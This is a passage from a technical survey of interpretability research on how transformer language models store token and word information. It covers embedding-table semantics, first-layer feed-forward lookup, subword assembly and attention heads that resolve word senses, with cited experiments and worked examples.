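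By this test, 60 clusters were unusual in concreteness, 36 in age of acquisition, 27 in pleasantness, 9 in iconicity and 6 in taboo. At the chosen threshold, chance would produce about 0.01 clusters per measure. However, a few of these results are based on only a handful of rated words. Grindrod and Grindrod also suspect that the iconicity result reflects something simpler, such as the number of syllables.

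Age of acquisition by itself is also weak evidence of meaning, because people tend to learn common words early and embedding tables record how common a token is. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.63 in GPT-2 between a token's frequency and the variance of the numbers in its vector. The concreteness and pleasantness results are harder to explain by frequency.

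Grindrod and Grindrod conclude that language models require a "lexical store" with semantic information about each word. Their results rule out the view that RoBERTa's starting vectors are mere labels. But Grindrod and Grindrod didn't remove the semantic information to see what the model could no longer do, so they haven't shown that the model requires it. The clusters are also coarse. Grouping "museum" with "hotel" and "stadium" shows that a museum is a kind of building, but not what people do there. And k-means assigns each token to exactly one cluster, so it could not show two senses of "archive" even if the vector held both.

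Researchers testing newer models have mostly studied other questions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the embedding tables of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and these reconstructed about 95% of the variance. But in the same study, autoencoders reconstructed the internal vectors of an untrained model about as well as those of a trained one, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that vectors encode meaning.

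### A feature for "archive" before the first layer

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues sparse autoencoder features, has a page for an "archive" feature in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. It is feature 17383 in a dictionary of 24,576 that Joseph Bloom trained on the vectors entering the first block, where the stream contains only the starting vector and the position vector. The feature is active at 0.018% of positions, and a language model labelled it "terms related to archives".

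The page also lists the tokens whose scores the feature raises most when the output matrix is applied to it directly:

| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| archive | 3.83 |
| archives | 3.04 |
| Archive | 2.47 |
| archived | 2.01 |
| catalogue | 1.38 |
| arch | 1.37 |

So GPT-2 represents the word, and the relation between its forms, without any feed-forward layer. Of the ten highest-scoring tokens, seven are forms of "archive" (some differ only in a capital or a leading space), two are forms of "arch", which shares its first letters, and one, "catalogue", is related only by meaning. The top ten don't separate the word's senses, since they include neither "library" nor "zip". Features for separate senses can appear only in later layers, once the vector includes context.

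GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to look up starting vectors and to score output tokens, so a direction that resembles the row for "archive" automatically gives "archive" a high score. The scores therefore don't mean that GPT-2 predicts "archive" after "archive". *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in this model, points out that a starting vector sent straight to the output would predict a repeat of the current token. The layers in between have to change the vector to prevent this.

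### The first feed-forward layer as a second embedding table

Sharing one matrix also makes the scores symmetric in a model with no blocks. The score of token $b$ after token $a$ would be $e_a\cdot e_b$, which is also the score of $a$ after $b$, so "Barack" would score as high after "Obama" as "Obama" does after "Barack". The network can avoid this by changing the starting vector early on, and the first feed-forward layer is well suited to do that.

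The starting vector alone is usually not enough to reproduce the model's prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and switched off every attention head and feed-forward neuron at one position, so that only the starting vector reached the output there. The prediction stayed the same in 12% of 150 cases.

*Copy Suppression* reports a more direct test of the first feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small. After running the first block as usual, the researchers subtracted the original starting vector from the stream, then ran the other eleven blocks. The average loss on 3,000 web documents was no worse, going from 3.047 to 3.044, so the first block's output must carry whatever later layers need from the starting vectors. With attention switched off, the first feed-forward layer's output for a bare starting vector depends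 only on the token. The paper calls this output the token's "effective embedding". One could compute it in advance for the whole vocabulary and store it as a second table.

However, the deletion test leaves the first attention layer's output in the stream and doesn't establish that the feed-forward output is the same in every context. Another experiment in *Copy Suppression* shows where the approximation fails, using a head in the eleventh block that finds earlier words in the text and lowers their scores. When the researchers kept only the part of the head's input at those words along the effective embedding, its attention to them fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

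They then replaced the effective embedding with a vector from a run in which each position could attend only to itself and a start-of-text marker, and the median fall shrank to 0.06. This vector also depends only on the token, but it has passed through ten blocks instead of one. Blocks after the first evidently add some more content that depends only on the token, but even with all of that content, the vector does not fully replace the one the head normally reads.

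In models with parallel attention and feed-forward layers, such as GPT-J and the Pythia models, the first feed-forward layer is by design a lookup table keyed by token. In models that run the two in sequence, the first feed-forward layer also receives the output of the first attention layer. The measurements by depth below address how much that attention layer adds.

### Neurons that detect one token

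Evidence about individual neurons comes from much larger models. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT family, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the plain feed-forward layer with a cut at zero, so each neuron is unambiguously on or off. They called a neuron a token detector if it met two conditions on a sample of more than five million tokens:

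- It fires at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens (at most five) appears.
- Those tokens account for at least 95% of the occasions on which it fires.

These conditions nearly match the definition of token-keyed storage. Unlike the deletion test of Geva and colleagues, they rule out a neuron that fires only for "archive" in texts about computing.

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons. Nearly all are in the lower half of the network, and each usually responds to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". Most layers cover tokens that the layers below do not, and together the detectors cover over 10,000 tokens, or about a fifth of the vocabulary. The true number of detectors may be somewhat higher, because in some early layers more than 70% of neurons never fired on a sample of 20 million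 tokens, and some of these could detect things that rarely occur.

The values of these neurons resemble the ones that Geva and colleagues described. The "weather" detector promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and the "title" detector promotes "holder" and "sponsor", which are likely next words, as in a bigram table. Voita and colleagues found that the values often also lower the score of the trigger itself. The "weather" detector lowers the score of "weather", and more than 80% of the detectors have a value that points away from their own trigger tokens. If the starting vector by itself predicts a repeat, this is one way to remove that prediction while adding useful ones.

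The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which normalises the vector after each layer instead of before it, doesn't have this pattern. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to position in the text regardless of the words, and whose values don't favour any meaningful set of tokens. They took this as evidence that feed-forward layers are more than key-value memories.

Newer work suggests that neurons devoted to one word are the exception in other designs too. Oskin studied the 12-layer model, which uses GELU, a smooth alternative to setting negative inputs to zero. He substituted hundreds of frequent tokens at one position in a range of contexts and ranked them by their average effect on each neuron. Of the forty tokens that drove a typical neuron most, about eleven were similar to one another in the embedding table, and these accounted for 28% of the neuron's response. The rest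 looked unrelated, but when Oskin sorted them by which earlier layers supplied the signal, they fell into mostly grammatical groups, such as auxiliary verbs or words that open a sentence.

### A lookup table inside a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders trained on deeper layers also learn many features that mainly represent single tokens. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2024) examined a public dictionary for GPT-2 small that Bloom had trained on the residual stream entering the ninth block. They estimated that 35–45% of its features mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They labelled the first 21 features by hand and found ones for "recipe", "told" and "example". They attribute this partly to the training data, where short, frequent sequences dominate, so an autoencoder reduces its error fastest by memorising them.

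Their remedy was to give the autoencoder a table with one vector per token. If $a$ is the model's vector at a position, $f(a)$ the active features and $t$ the current token, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(a) + b + L_t ,$$

where $L_t$ is the table's row for $t$. The row starts out as the vector the model computes for $t$ with no text before it, and training then adjusts it. The features no longer have to record which token is present and can describe what the context has changed. For "archive", $L_t$ would hold what all its occurrences share, and a feature could add that the text is about software.

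On GPT-2 small, the version with a table was as accurate as the one without, used about 25% fewer active features, and trained in a sixth to a tenth of the time. In each dictionary, fewer than 5% of the features responded to any single token presented without context. The table also helped in Pythia 1.4B, a 24-layer model. Replacing the real vector at layer 12 with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 4.5% with the table and 7.6% without it. At layer 20 the increases were 12.1% and 15.5%, so the table still helped near the output, though by a smaller proportion. These autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the comparison is preliminary.

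Dooms and Wilhelm ran a simpler test without an autoencoder. They compared the vector at the last position of a text with the vectors the model computes for each vocabulary token on its own, and picked the most similar one. At every layer, the closest match for more than 20% of the texts came from the token at that position or a near-identical variant. This was true even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

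Both results are about the residual stream, so they don't show which layers put the token information there. Some of it could be the starting vector, which nothing has cancelled. The table also adds some 50,000 vectors that an ordinary autoencoder lacks, which would improve the fit somewhat in any case. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) nevertheless reports that autoencoders trained on single positions still favour surface features, as the 2024 dictionaries did.

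### The token's share of a layer's output, by depth

To measure how much of a layer's output the token fixes, one can compare the layer's average output for each token with its output at individual occurrences. Let $f_\ell(t,c)$ be the output of feed-forward layer $\ell$ for token $t$ in context $c$, $\bar f_\ell(t)$ its average over contexts, and $\bar f_\ell$ the average over everything. The token's share of the variance is

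$$R_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\lVert \bar f_\ell(t)-\bar f_\ell\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{t,c}\,\lVert f_\ell(t,c)-\bar f_\ell\rVert^2} .$$

If $R_\ell$ is 1, context makes no difference and a lookup table could replace the layer. If it is 0, every token has the same average output.

A moderate token share is compatible with context-keyed storage. The invented neuron from the first section has an activation at "archive" of 0.5 in texts about libraries and 1.5 in texts about software, and zero at other tokens. If "archive" makes up half the positions and the two kinds of text are equally common, the token's share is two thirds. With the stricter bias, the neuron fires only at "archive" in texts about software, but the token's share is still one third because the neuron's average activation is higher at "archive" than elsewhere.

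In ordinary text, "archive" tends to occur near certain other words, so its average output partly reflects its usual context. Substituting different tokens into the same contexts avoids this. The averages should also be tested on texts that weren't used to compute them, since an average over a few occurrences partly fits the quirks of those occurrences.

Oskin used substitution to measure a closely related quantity, the token's share of the variance in each neuron's input. This share is 1 by definition before the first attention layer, and any later drop is due to context. The models below all have GPT-2 small's 12-layer design but differ in their activation function. The last column gives an upper limit derived from the published ranges.

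| Activation function | Token's share at the first feed-forward layer | Block where attention adds most context | Token's share at that block's feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.99 | second | at most 0.44 |
| ReLU (cut at zero) | 1.00 | fourth | at most 0.19 |
| Sigmoid | 0.96 | second | at most 0.02 |
| Softplus | 0.88 | sixth | at most 0.57 |

Across all six models that Oskin trained, the token's share at the first feed-forward layer was between 0.85 and 1.00. This is good evidence that the first layer works almost as a table in models of this design, even when attention comes before it. This behavior may end as early as the second block, where context already accounts for more than half of the neurons' input in the GELU model. The vector at a position turns by 81 degrees across the first block and by only 10 to 18 degrees across each later one, which is consistent with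 the finding that GPT-2 small can work without its starting vectors after the first block.

However, these measurements are of neurons' inputs, and a threshold can turn a small difference in input into a large difference in output. The models are also small, and the differences between them show that the number of layers does not fix the depth at which context outweighs the token. In later blocks of the GELU model, the token still accounts for 61–98% of the variance in what attention heads read from a position, so the heads must be using directions in the residual stream where the token remains prominent.

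*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) suggests that the token matters less near the output of GPT-2 Medium. The study trained a gate to predict at which positions a feed-forward layer needs its nonlinear step. In the last layer, the gate scored 0.567 from the starting vector alone and 0.605 from what the network had added to it (guessing scores 0.5). The paper attributes the second score to context, but what the network had added includes the output of the first feed-forward layer, which depends almost entirely on the token, so the split probably understates the token's role.

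*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that, on average, a single fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors in any layer of GPT-2, BERT or the earlier non-transformer model ELMo. This is compatible with a large token share because the 5% figure measures only variation among occurrences of the same word, whereas $R_\ell$ also counts the differences between words. The vectors for "archive" can all lie far from those for "weather" and still vary among themselves in many directions. Any difference between "archive" as a record office and "archive" as a compressed file has to lie in that variation, which a table indexed by token leaves out.

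## How word pieces are assembled into whole words

A table indexed by token has no row for a word that the tokenizer splits. Many vocabularies include the common word "archive" as a single token, but rarer related words are often split. Suppose a tokenizer splits "archivist" into "archiv" and "ist". The token "ist" also ends "dentist" and "tourist", so a lookup based on "ist" alone can't return anything specific to people who keep records. At "archiv", the causal mask hides the ending, so the model can only put the word together at its last piece or later.

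The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", as Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. No piece means north or east, and "astern" could also end "southeastern". Anything the model retrieves for the whole word therefore depends on context, even though that context is only the earlier pieces of the same word.

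### Signs that a model recognises whole words

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 7B splits into two to four tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping those that typically begin or end words in those positions. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish words from nonwords by the vector at the last piece. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few of the 32 layers and reached 89% at layer 13. (Layer numbers for the Llama models here start from zero, so layer 1 is the second block.) At the second-to-last piece, accuracy reached only 61%, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

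The model has therefore learned something about which combinations are words, but it may represent how familiar a combination is rather than store an entry for each word. The classifier's mistakes are consistent with this, since it labeled the rare word "Unitarianism" a nonword and "nonwith" a word.

To test whether the vector identifies the particular word, Kaplan and colleagues artificially split single-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and looked for the vocabulary entry whose starting vector was closest to the vector at the last piece. At layer 15, it was the original word more than 80% of the time. Words that the tokenizer already splits have no starting vector to compare with, so for these the researchers inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt for repeating a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. For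 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the whole word. These words may be missing from what the paper calls the model's "inner lexicon", or the prompt may have failed to bring them out.

An assembled vector can replace the word pieces in the input. Kaplan and colleagues added about 10,100 such words to the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B, each with one vector derived from the model's internal state. They trained two correction matrices for the new entries and left the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the modified model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original. Later layers can therefore use a vector for "archivist" much as they use the vector of an ordinary token, and memory cells in those layers could respond to the word as a unit. In Arabic, only 16% of the words they tried could be read out as whole words, so the method has limits outside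 English.

Feucht and colleagues found complementary evidence of word assembly in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at each layer. At the last piece of a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy at identifying that piece and the earlier ones fell sharply in the early layers. Other positions didn't show this drop. The same drop occurred at the end of names such as "Star Wars", where much of the information that models retrieve about the named thing also accumulates.

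So at "ist", it soon becomes hard to identify the token as "ist" with a linear probe. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and interpret it as a sign of a process that replaces pieces with a word. The term may be too strong, because a linear probe can miss information that the model has kept in another form. The effect is also much clearer on average than in single cases. When they searched Wikipedia articles for token sequences with strong erasure in Llama 2 7B, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 sequences they recovered were words or names, but these made up less than 2% of the multi-token words and names in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names.

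Dooms and Wilhelm found that a fixed vector per token helps to reconstruct the stream even in deep layers. It probably helps less at the last piece of a word, because the fixed vector for a piece like "ist" describes something the model has largely stopped representing there.

### Attention brings the earlier pieces to the last one

Information about "archiv" can reach the position of "ist" only through attention. Kaplan and colleagues studied 5,571 two-piece words and found that in layers 1 and 2, the last piece put much more attention on the first piece than a single-token word put on the token before it. From layer 3 to layer 17, it put less. Attention weights show which positions a head takes information from, but not whether the rest of the model uses that information.

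Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested that by activation patching. They artificially split single-token words so that the model's vector for the intact word could serve as a reference. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity at layer 30 between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the intact word. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. When "advanced" is split as "ad" and "vanced", assembly succeeds and the model continues with words such as "technology", but when it is split as "advance" and "d", assembly fails and the model continues with "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" began a new word.

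Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that work with splits that fail. In about 6,400 pairs, the two words share their last piece, as in "po" + "or" (which works) and "err" + "or" (which fails). In about 6,250 others, they share their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" (which works) and "fo" + "od" (which fails). The researchers copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, then measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. A score of 0% means no effect, and 100% means the failed run now represents that word as well as the successful run does.

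| What differs within the pair | Attention output | Feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|
| First piece ("po" or "err" before "or") | 53% at layer 1 | at most 28%, at layer 2 |
| Last piece ("lder" or "od" after "fo") | 1% at layer 1 | 53% at layer 1 |

When the first piece differs, the attention output of layer 1 has a larger effect than any other single component, including every feed-forward layer. Patching this output also raised agreement with the intact word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, while a patch from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%. The effect was much smaller for ordinary pairs of neighbouring words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the same operation closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words.

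Three of the layer's heads account for most of the effect, together closing 39% of the gap. Their output points only very slightly towards the starting vector of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, so they don't produce a finished word. Busigin and Pinter describe the output as a nudge that depends on the first piece.

In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along. In two-piece words, the vector at the last position contains 80% of the needed difference by layer 2. It doesn't reach that level until layer 5 in three-piece words that differ in the first piece, or until layer 6 in six-piece words. Corrupting all the middle positions of a five-piece word at layer 2 lowered its canonicity by 21%.

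The process has the same two stages in all twelve models the researchers tested, but its depth varies with how a model represents position. Llama 2, Gemma 2, Pythia and GPT-J use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between two tokens. For two-piece words, these models reach the 80% mark by layers 1 to 3. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, which add a learned vector for each absolute position, don't reach it until layers 5 to 10. Attending to the previous token may be easier when relative position is directly available, but Busigin and Pinter haven't tested this explanation. GPT-2's first feed-forward layer, whose output depends almost entirely on the current token, runs well before the model has finished assembling words.

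In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the extreme case, where models read questions one character at a time. They decoded the vectors at every layer and counted how many of the original tokens appeared among the top five candidates at any position. At the best layer, the share was 96–97% for Gemma 2 9B, 56–71% for Llama 3.2 3B and 51–55% for Qwen2.5 7B. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the first five layers lowered the share of tokens recovered. Blocking it from an early layer onwards lowered accuracy on the questions much more than blocking it from a late layer.

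The models also use the recovered words. When Yang and colleagues subtracted each word's direction from the stream at its characters, accuracy fell substantially if they started in early layers but changed little if they started in late ones. However, the peak recovery score does not predict how much accuracy different models lose. On the easier set of science questions, Qwen recovered 54% of tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama recovered 70% and lost 35.8. Recovery in early layers seems to matter more, at least among models of the same family.

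### What the feed-forward layers add

The meaning of "patrolling", an example from Feucht and colleagues, doesn't follow from "pat" and "rolling", so some of the model's weights must record what the combination means. Attention weights could hold some of this information. The evidence that feed-forward layers contribute comes from experiments that remove or replace their output.

Busigin and Pinter assign the second stage to feed-forward layers, which combine the signal from attention with the vector of the last piece. When two words share the first piece, layer 1 attention delivers nearly the same vector in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect. The 53% in the lower right of the table is the evidence that the feed-forward layer combines the two inputs. But the patch that produced this result also brings in whatever the layer outputs for "lder" in any word. A control that patches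 in the output for "lder" from a word with a different first piece, such as "builder", would separate the two contributions.

Removing the layer 1 feed-forward output at a word's last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the layer 0 output had a similar effect. Removing any single feed-forward layer after layer 3 had almost no effect.

Kaplan and colleagues studied the same model but concluded that feed-forward layers retrieve the word, starting around layers 3 and 4. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for feed-forward outputs whose closest vocabulary entry was the whole word. When they set those outputs to zero, in about 5% of layers per word, the share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had little effect.

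The method itself partly causes that drop, because the researchers used the same lens to choose the outputs and to score the result. Their second test avoids this problem by measuring the model's behaviour. They split the names of countries into word pieces and asked the model for the capitals. It answered 88% correctly with nothing removed, 74% after they removed random feed-forward outputs, and 41% after they removed the outputs that matched the country's name.

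The results conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Busigin and Pinter removed the same layer for every word, which would hide the effect if different words depend on different layers, or if several layers can supply the same word. Kaplan and colleagues allow for this by calling the lexicon "soft", meaning that it combines several vectors and may store a word in more than one layer. The two teams also measured different things. By layer 2, the stream may contain enough information to identify the word as "eating", while the direction of the starting vector for "eating" becomes prominent only later, when feed-forward layers strengthen it.

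Busigin and Pinter also argue that the feed-forward layer does not retrieve discrete records. When they multiplied the layer 1 output by a factor between 0 and 4, canonicity rose smoothly up to 1 and then declined, without a jump. This doesn't settle the matter, because the scaling happens after the layer has computed its output, so even a perfect lookup table would probably give a smooth curve. Varying the layer's input gradually from one word to another and looking for a jump would be a better test. Geva and colleagues' memory-cell description doesn't require a jump either, since in it the layer adds up many cells with graded coefficients.

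Yang and colleagues do not test how much the feed-forward layers contribute. All three studies support the view that attention in early layers combines the pieces, and two also find that feed-forward layers have a causal role, but none identifies cells that hold "archivist". The patching evidence comes only from words that have a token of their own. Rare words and names that are always split into pieces have no single-token vector to compare with, so it is still unclear how much attention and the feed-forward layers each contribute to assembling them.

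Some words may need little storage because the model can build them from their parts. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran two pieces through a model separately, added their vectors and applied a single rotation fitted on other words. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the result was often closest to the vector of the correct whole word in most layers. In Llama 3 and 3.1, this worked only moderately at the embedding table and hardly at all in later layers, which may mean that these models rely more on memorised combinations. Llama did well in the middle layers when it processed both pieces together, but by then the last piece's vector may already contain the assembled word, so that result is weak evidence about whether addition works.

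In all the models, the sum worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for roots such as "limit". By that pattern, "archivist" should be easier to build from its pieces than "archive" is from "arch" and "ive".

### How feed-forward layers change the mix of context

A feed-forward layer cannot move information between positions, but it can change how much each earlier word influences the vector it receives. In an invented example without biases, two neurons process the vector at "ist". The piece "archiv" contributes 2 to the first neuron's input and 1 to the second's, while "ist" contributes 1 and −3. These contribution vectors have lengths of about 2.2 for "archiv" and 3.2 for "ist", so "ist" has more influence. The first neuron's total is 3, so it stays on. The second's is −2, which the activation function sets to zero. That leaves 2 from "archiv" and 1 from "ist",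 so "archiv" now has more influence.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. They divided each layer's output into contributions from all input positions. To include the feed-forward layer in this division, they used integrated gradients, a method for dividing the output of a nonlinear function among its inputs. They tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa and the smallest GPT-2 and OPT models. Feed-forward layers changed the ranking of influences by 0.21 on average in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, on a scale where 0 means no change.

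One of the researchers categorized the 50 pairs of tokens that each layer strengthened most. These often included pieces of one word, words in a fixed phrase or name, and repetitions of the same token. How often two tokens occur together explained little of the strengthening, with correlations of only 0.06 to 0.14. The pattern is consistent with feed-forward layers helping to join pieces such as "archiv" and "ist", but a stronger link between two pieces doesn't show that a layer stores an entry for the word.

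The surrounding components then undo much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward layer is more than twice as long as the layer's output, so adding the two restores much of the original balance. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector, also shrinks a few dimensions in which the feed-forward output is unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest normalisation weights, the average feed-forward effect fell to 0.09 in BERT and to almost zero (0.02) in GPT-2. The bypass cancels less of the change in GPT-2's early layers, where the feed-forward output is larger relative to the bypassing vector.

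## How a word with several senses gets the right one

Because "archive" starts from the same vector in every text, later layers have to determine which sense applies. Researchers have identified some of the attention heads that bring in the necessary context, but they know much less about what the feed-forward layers contribute.

### Several senses in one vector

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues worked out how a single vector can hold several senses in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2018). They studied older word vectors, which are fixed for each word, like the rows of an embedding table. In their account, the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word:

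$$v_{\text{archive}} \approx \alpha_1\, v_{\text{record office}} + \alpha_2\, v_{\text{compressed file}} + \dots$$

The vector of a word with several senses is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses, with larger weights for more frequent senses. To test this, Arora and colleagues merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous ones, and each merged word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors. To find the senses of real words, they looked for a set of about 2,000 directions that could approximate any word's vector by combining about five of them. Sparse autoencoders later applied the same idea to the internal vectors of transformers.

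The embedding tables of transformers seem to mix senses in a similar way. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, lists the nearest neighbours of "rock" in BERT's table. They include "stone" and "boulder", but also "pop" and "punk". "Metal", which fits both groups, comes third. When a word has related senses, as "archive" does, the content they share appears in every term of the sum and adds up, while the content specific to each sense keeps only that sense's weight.

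Backpack models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in *Backpack Language Models* (2023), keep the parts of the sum separate. Every token has several sense vectors, 16 in the main model. The vector that predicts the next token at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i}\;\sum_{m=1}^{16} a_{ijm}\; s_m(t_j),$$

where $s_m(t_j)$ is sense vector $m$ of the token at position $j$. A transformer computes the weights $a_{ijm}$ from the context, and none of them is negative. The sense vectors come from a feed-forward network that receives only the token's embedding, so a table could hold them all.

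A Backpack's sense vectors are token-keyed, and the context only determines how much each one counts. A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. So a model can separate senses without a context-keyed store of sense vectors, though with somewhat more parameters. However, the sense vectors don't correspond neatly to dictionary senses, because training determines what each one holds. The transformer that computes the sense vectors' weights also has feed-forward layers, which may store context-keyed knowledge.

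### From a cue to a sense

An invented example shows how an ordinary transformer could select a sense. Let $r$ and $f$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the record-office and compressed-file senses of "archive", and suppose the word's starting vector is $0.7r + 0.3f$. In "Unzip the archive", a head at "archive" attends to "Unzip" and adds $0.6f$, so the vector becomes $0.7r + 0.9f$. The record-office component is unchanged, but the compressed-file component is now larger.

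The feed-forward layer then receives this sum. Suppose it has two cells without biases, one with the key $r - f$ and the other with the key $f - r$:

| Vector at "archive" | Coefficient of the record-office cell | Coefficient of the compressed-file cell |
|---|---|---|
| $0.7r + 0.3f$ (no cue) | 0.4 | 0 |
| $0.7r + 0.9f$ (after "Unzip") | 0 | 0.2 |

Attention has changed the relative strength of the two senses, and this change makes the feed-forward layer switch from one cell to the other. These keys compare the two senses, whereas each context-keyed cell in the earlier three-cell example required both the token and a topic.

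A model can sometimes select a sense by addition alone, without this second step. Suppose the word's starting vector adds one point each to the scores of "documents" and "files", and the information attention brings from "Unzip" adds two points each to "files" and "software". Then "software" gets two points and "documents" one, while the right continuation, "files", gets three because both the word and the cue add to its score.

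Adding the contributions of individual words fails when only their combination predicts the continuation. If neither "hot" nor "dog" raises the score of "mustard" by itself, adding their contributions won't raise it after "hot dog" either. A feed-forward neuron that activates only when both words are present can raise it. A dedicated attention head could too, since the weight it gives to "hot" can depend on the word "dog", but a model has far fewer heads than feed-forward neurons. To find out how much the feed-forward layers contribute, researchers therefore have to separate knowledge tied to the combination from the effect of simply adding a topic.

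### Heads that attend to the cue

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied the attention step in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. They used 504 pairs of sentences that contain the same ambiguous noun and differ only in the word before it, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Each noun appears in four sentences, two for each of two senses, which makes four pairs with different senses and two with the same sense. People had rated how related the noun's meanings were in each pair, from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (same sense).

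For every layer, Rivière and Trott calculated the cosine distance between the noun's vectors in the two sentences. They measured how much of the variance in the human ratings these distances explained. At each model's best layer, the distances explained 15% for the 14-million-parameter model, 52.4% for the 410-million one and 59.8% for the 6.9-billion one. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, did slightly worse than the 6.9-billion one.

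For comparison, the average agreement between human annotators is 64%. A model could score higher than this, because averaged ratings contain less noise than one person's. The measure shows how closely distances between vectors follow human judgements, not how often a model continues a sentence in the right sense.

In the smallest model, two heads in layer 3 (counting from one) stood out for their attention to the disambiguating word, which received 76% of one head's attention on average. During training, attention to this word rose at about the same time as the match with human ratings, with sharp changes around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. Changes in some heads' attention accounted for up to 77% of the variance in that match over training. The 410-million-parameter model had more such heads, mostly in layers 1 to 4, with a few close to the output.

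A head that always looks at the previous word would also find "marinated" in "marinated lamb". Rivière and Trott therefore ran three further tests:

- They subtracted each head's usual attention to the previous token from its attention to the cue. By the end of training, only one head in the smallest model still showed a significant excess. In the 410-million model, 11 heads passed.
- They put words between the cue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head that had passed the first test in the smallest model now attended mainly to "of", while the other head in layer 3 still found "friendly". Several heads in the larger model also found the cue.
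- They changed the cue's part of speech, as in "He swung the bat" or "The pond was drained". The smallest model used almost entirely separate sets of heads for verbs and nouns, mostly in layer 6. A few heads in the larger model attended to both kinds of cue.

The smallest model thus seems to resolve ambiguity with heads that have narrower functions, such as finding the word before a noun. Some heads in the larger model behave more like general detectors of context cues, but they may not be specific to ambiguity. Rivière and Trott didn't test whether the same heads link "marinated" to an unambiguous noun such as "pork".

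To test whether the heads matter, they set each target head's query and key matrices to zero. The head then can't choose positions by their content, but it still copies information as before. They compared the damage with that from zeroing other heads in the same layer. In the smallest model, zeroing the target heads lowered the explained variance by 0.03 more, averaged over training, an extra loss of 21 percentage points as a share of the intact model's score. When they instead reset the matrices to their values after the first training step, the extra losses were 0.05 and 33 percentage points.

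In the 410-million-parameter model, ablating target heads had an extra effect of only 0.001 on average across layers, and none in the best layer, the last of 24. The model has 384 heads, so others can probably supply the same cue. The layer containing the most attentive head also varies between training runs. Among nine versions of the smallest model with different random starting values, it was layer 3 in about half and layer 4 in the others.

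Pythia's attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel, so what a head adds in layer 3 doesn't reach a feed-forward layer until layer 4. The loss that Rivière and Trott measured at the output of layer 3 in the smallest model must therefore come directly from attention. But they didn't ablate any feed-forward layers, so their experiment doesn't show how much the later ones add or how much the earlier ones helped prepare the cue.

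### Can one key retrieve several values?

In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) argue that a feed-forward memory must offer several values for one key and choose between them by context. For example, "Space Needle" should lead to "Seattle" in a question about its location and to "observatory" in one about its function. They suggest that three cells could be enough, one for the name, one for geography and one for the function of a building. The name cell would be active in both cases, and the context would determine which of the other two is also active.

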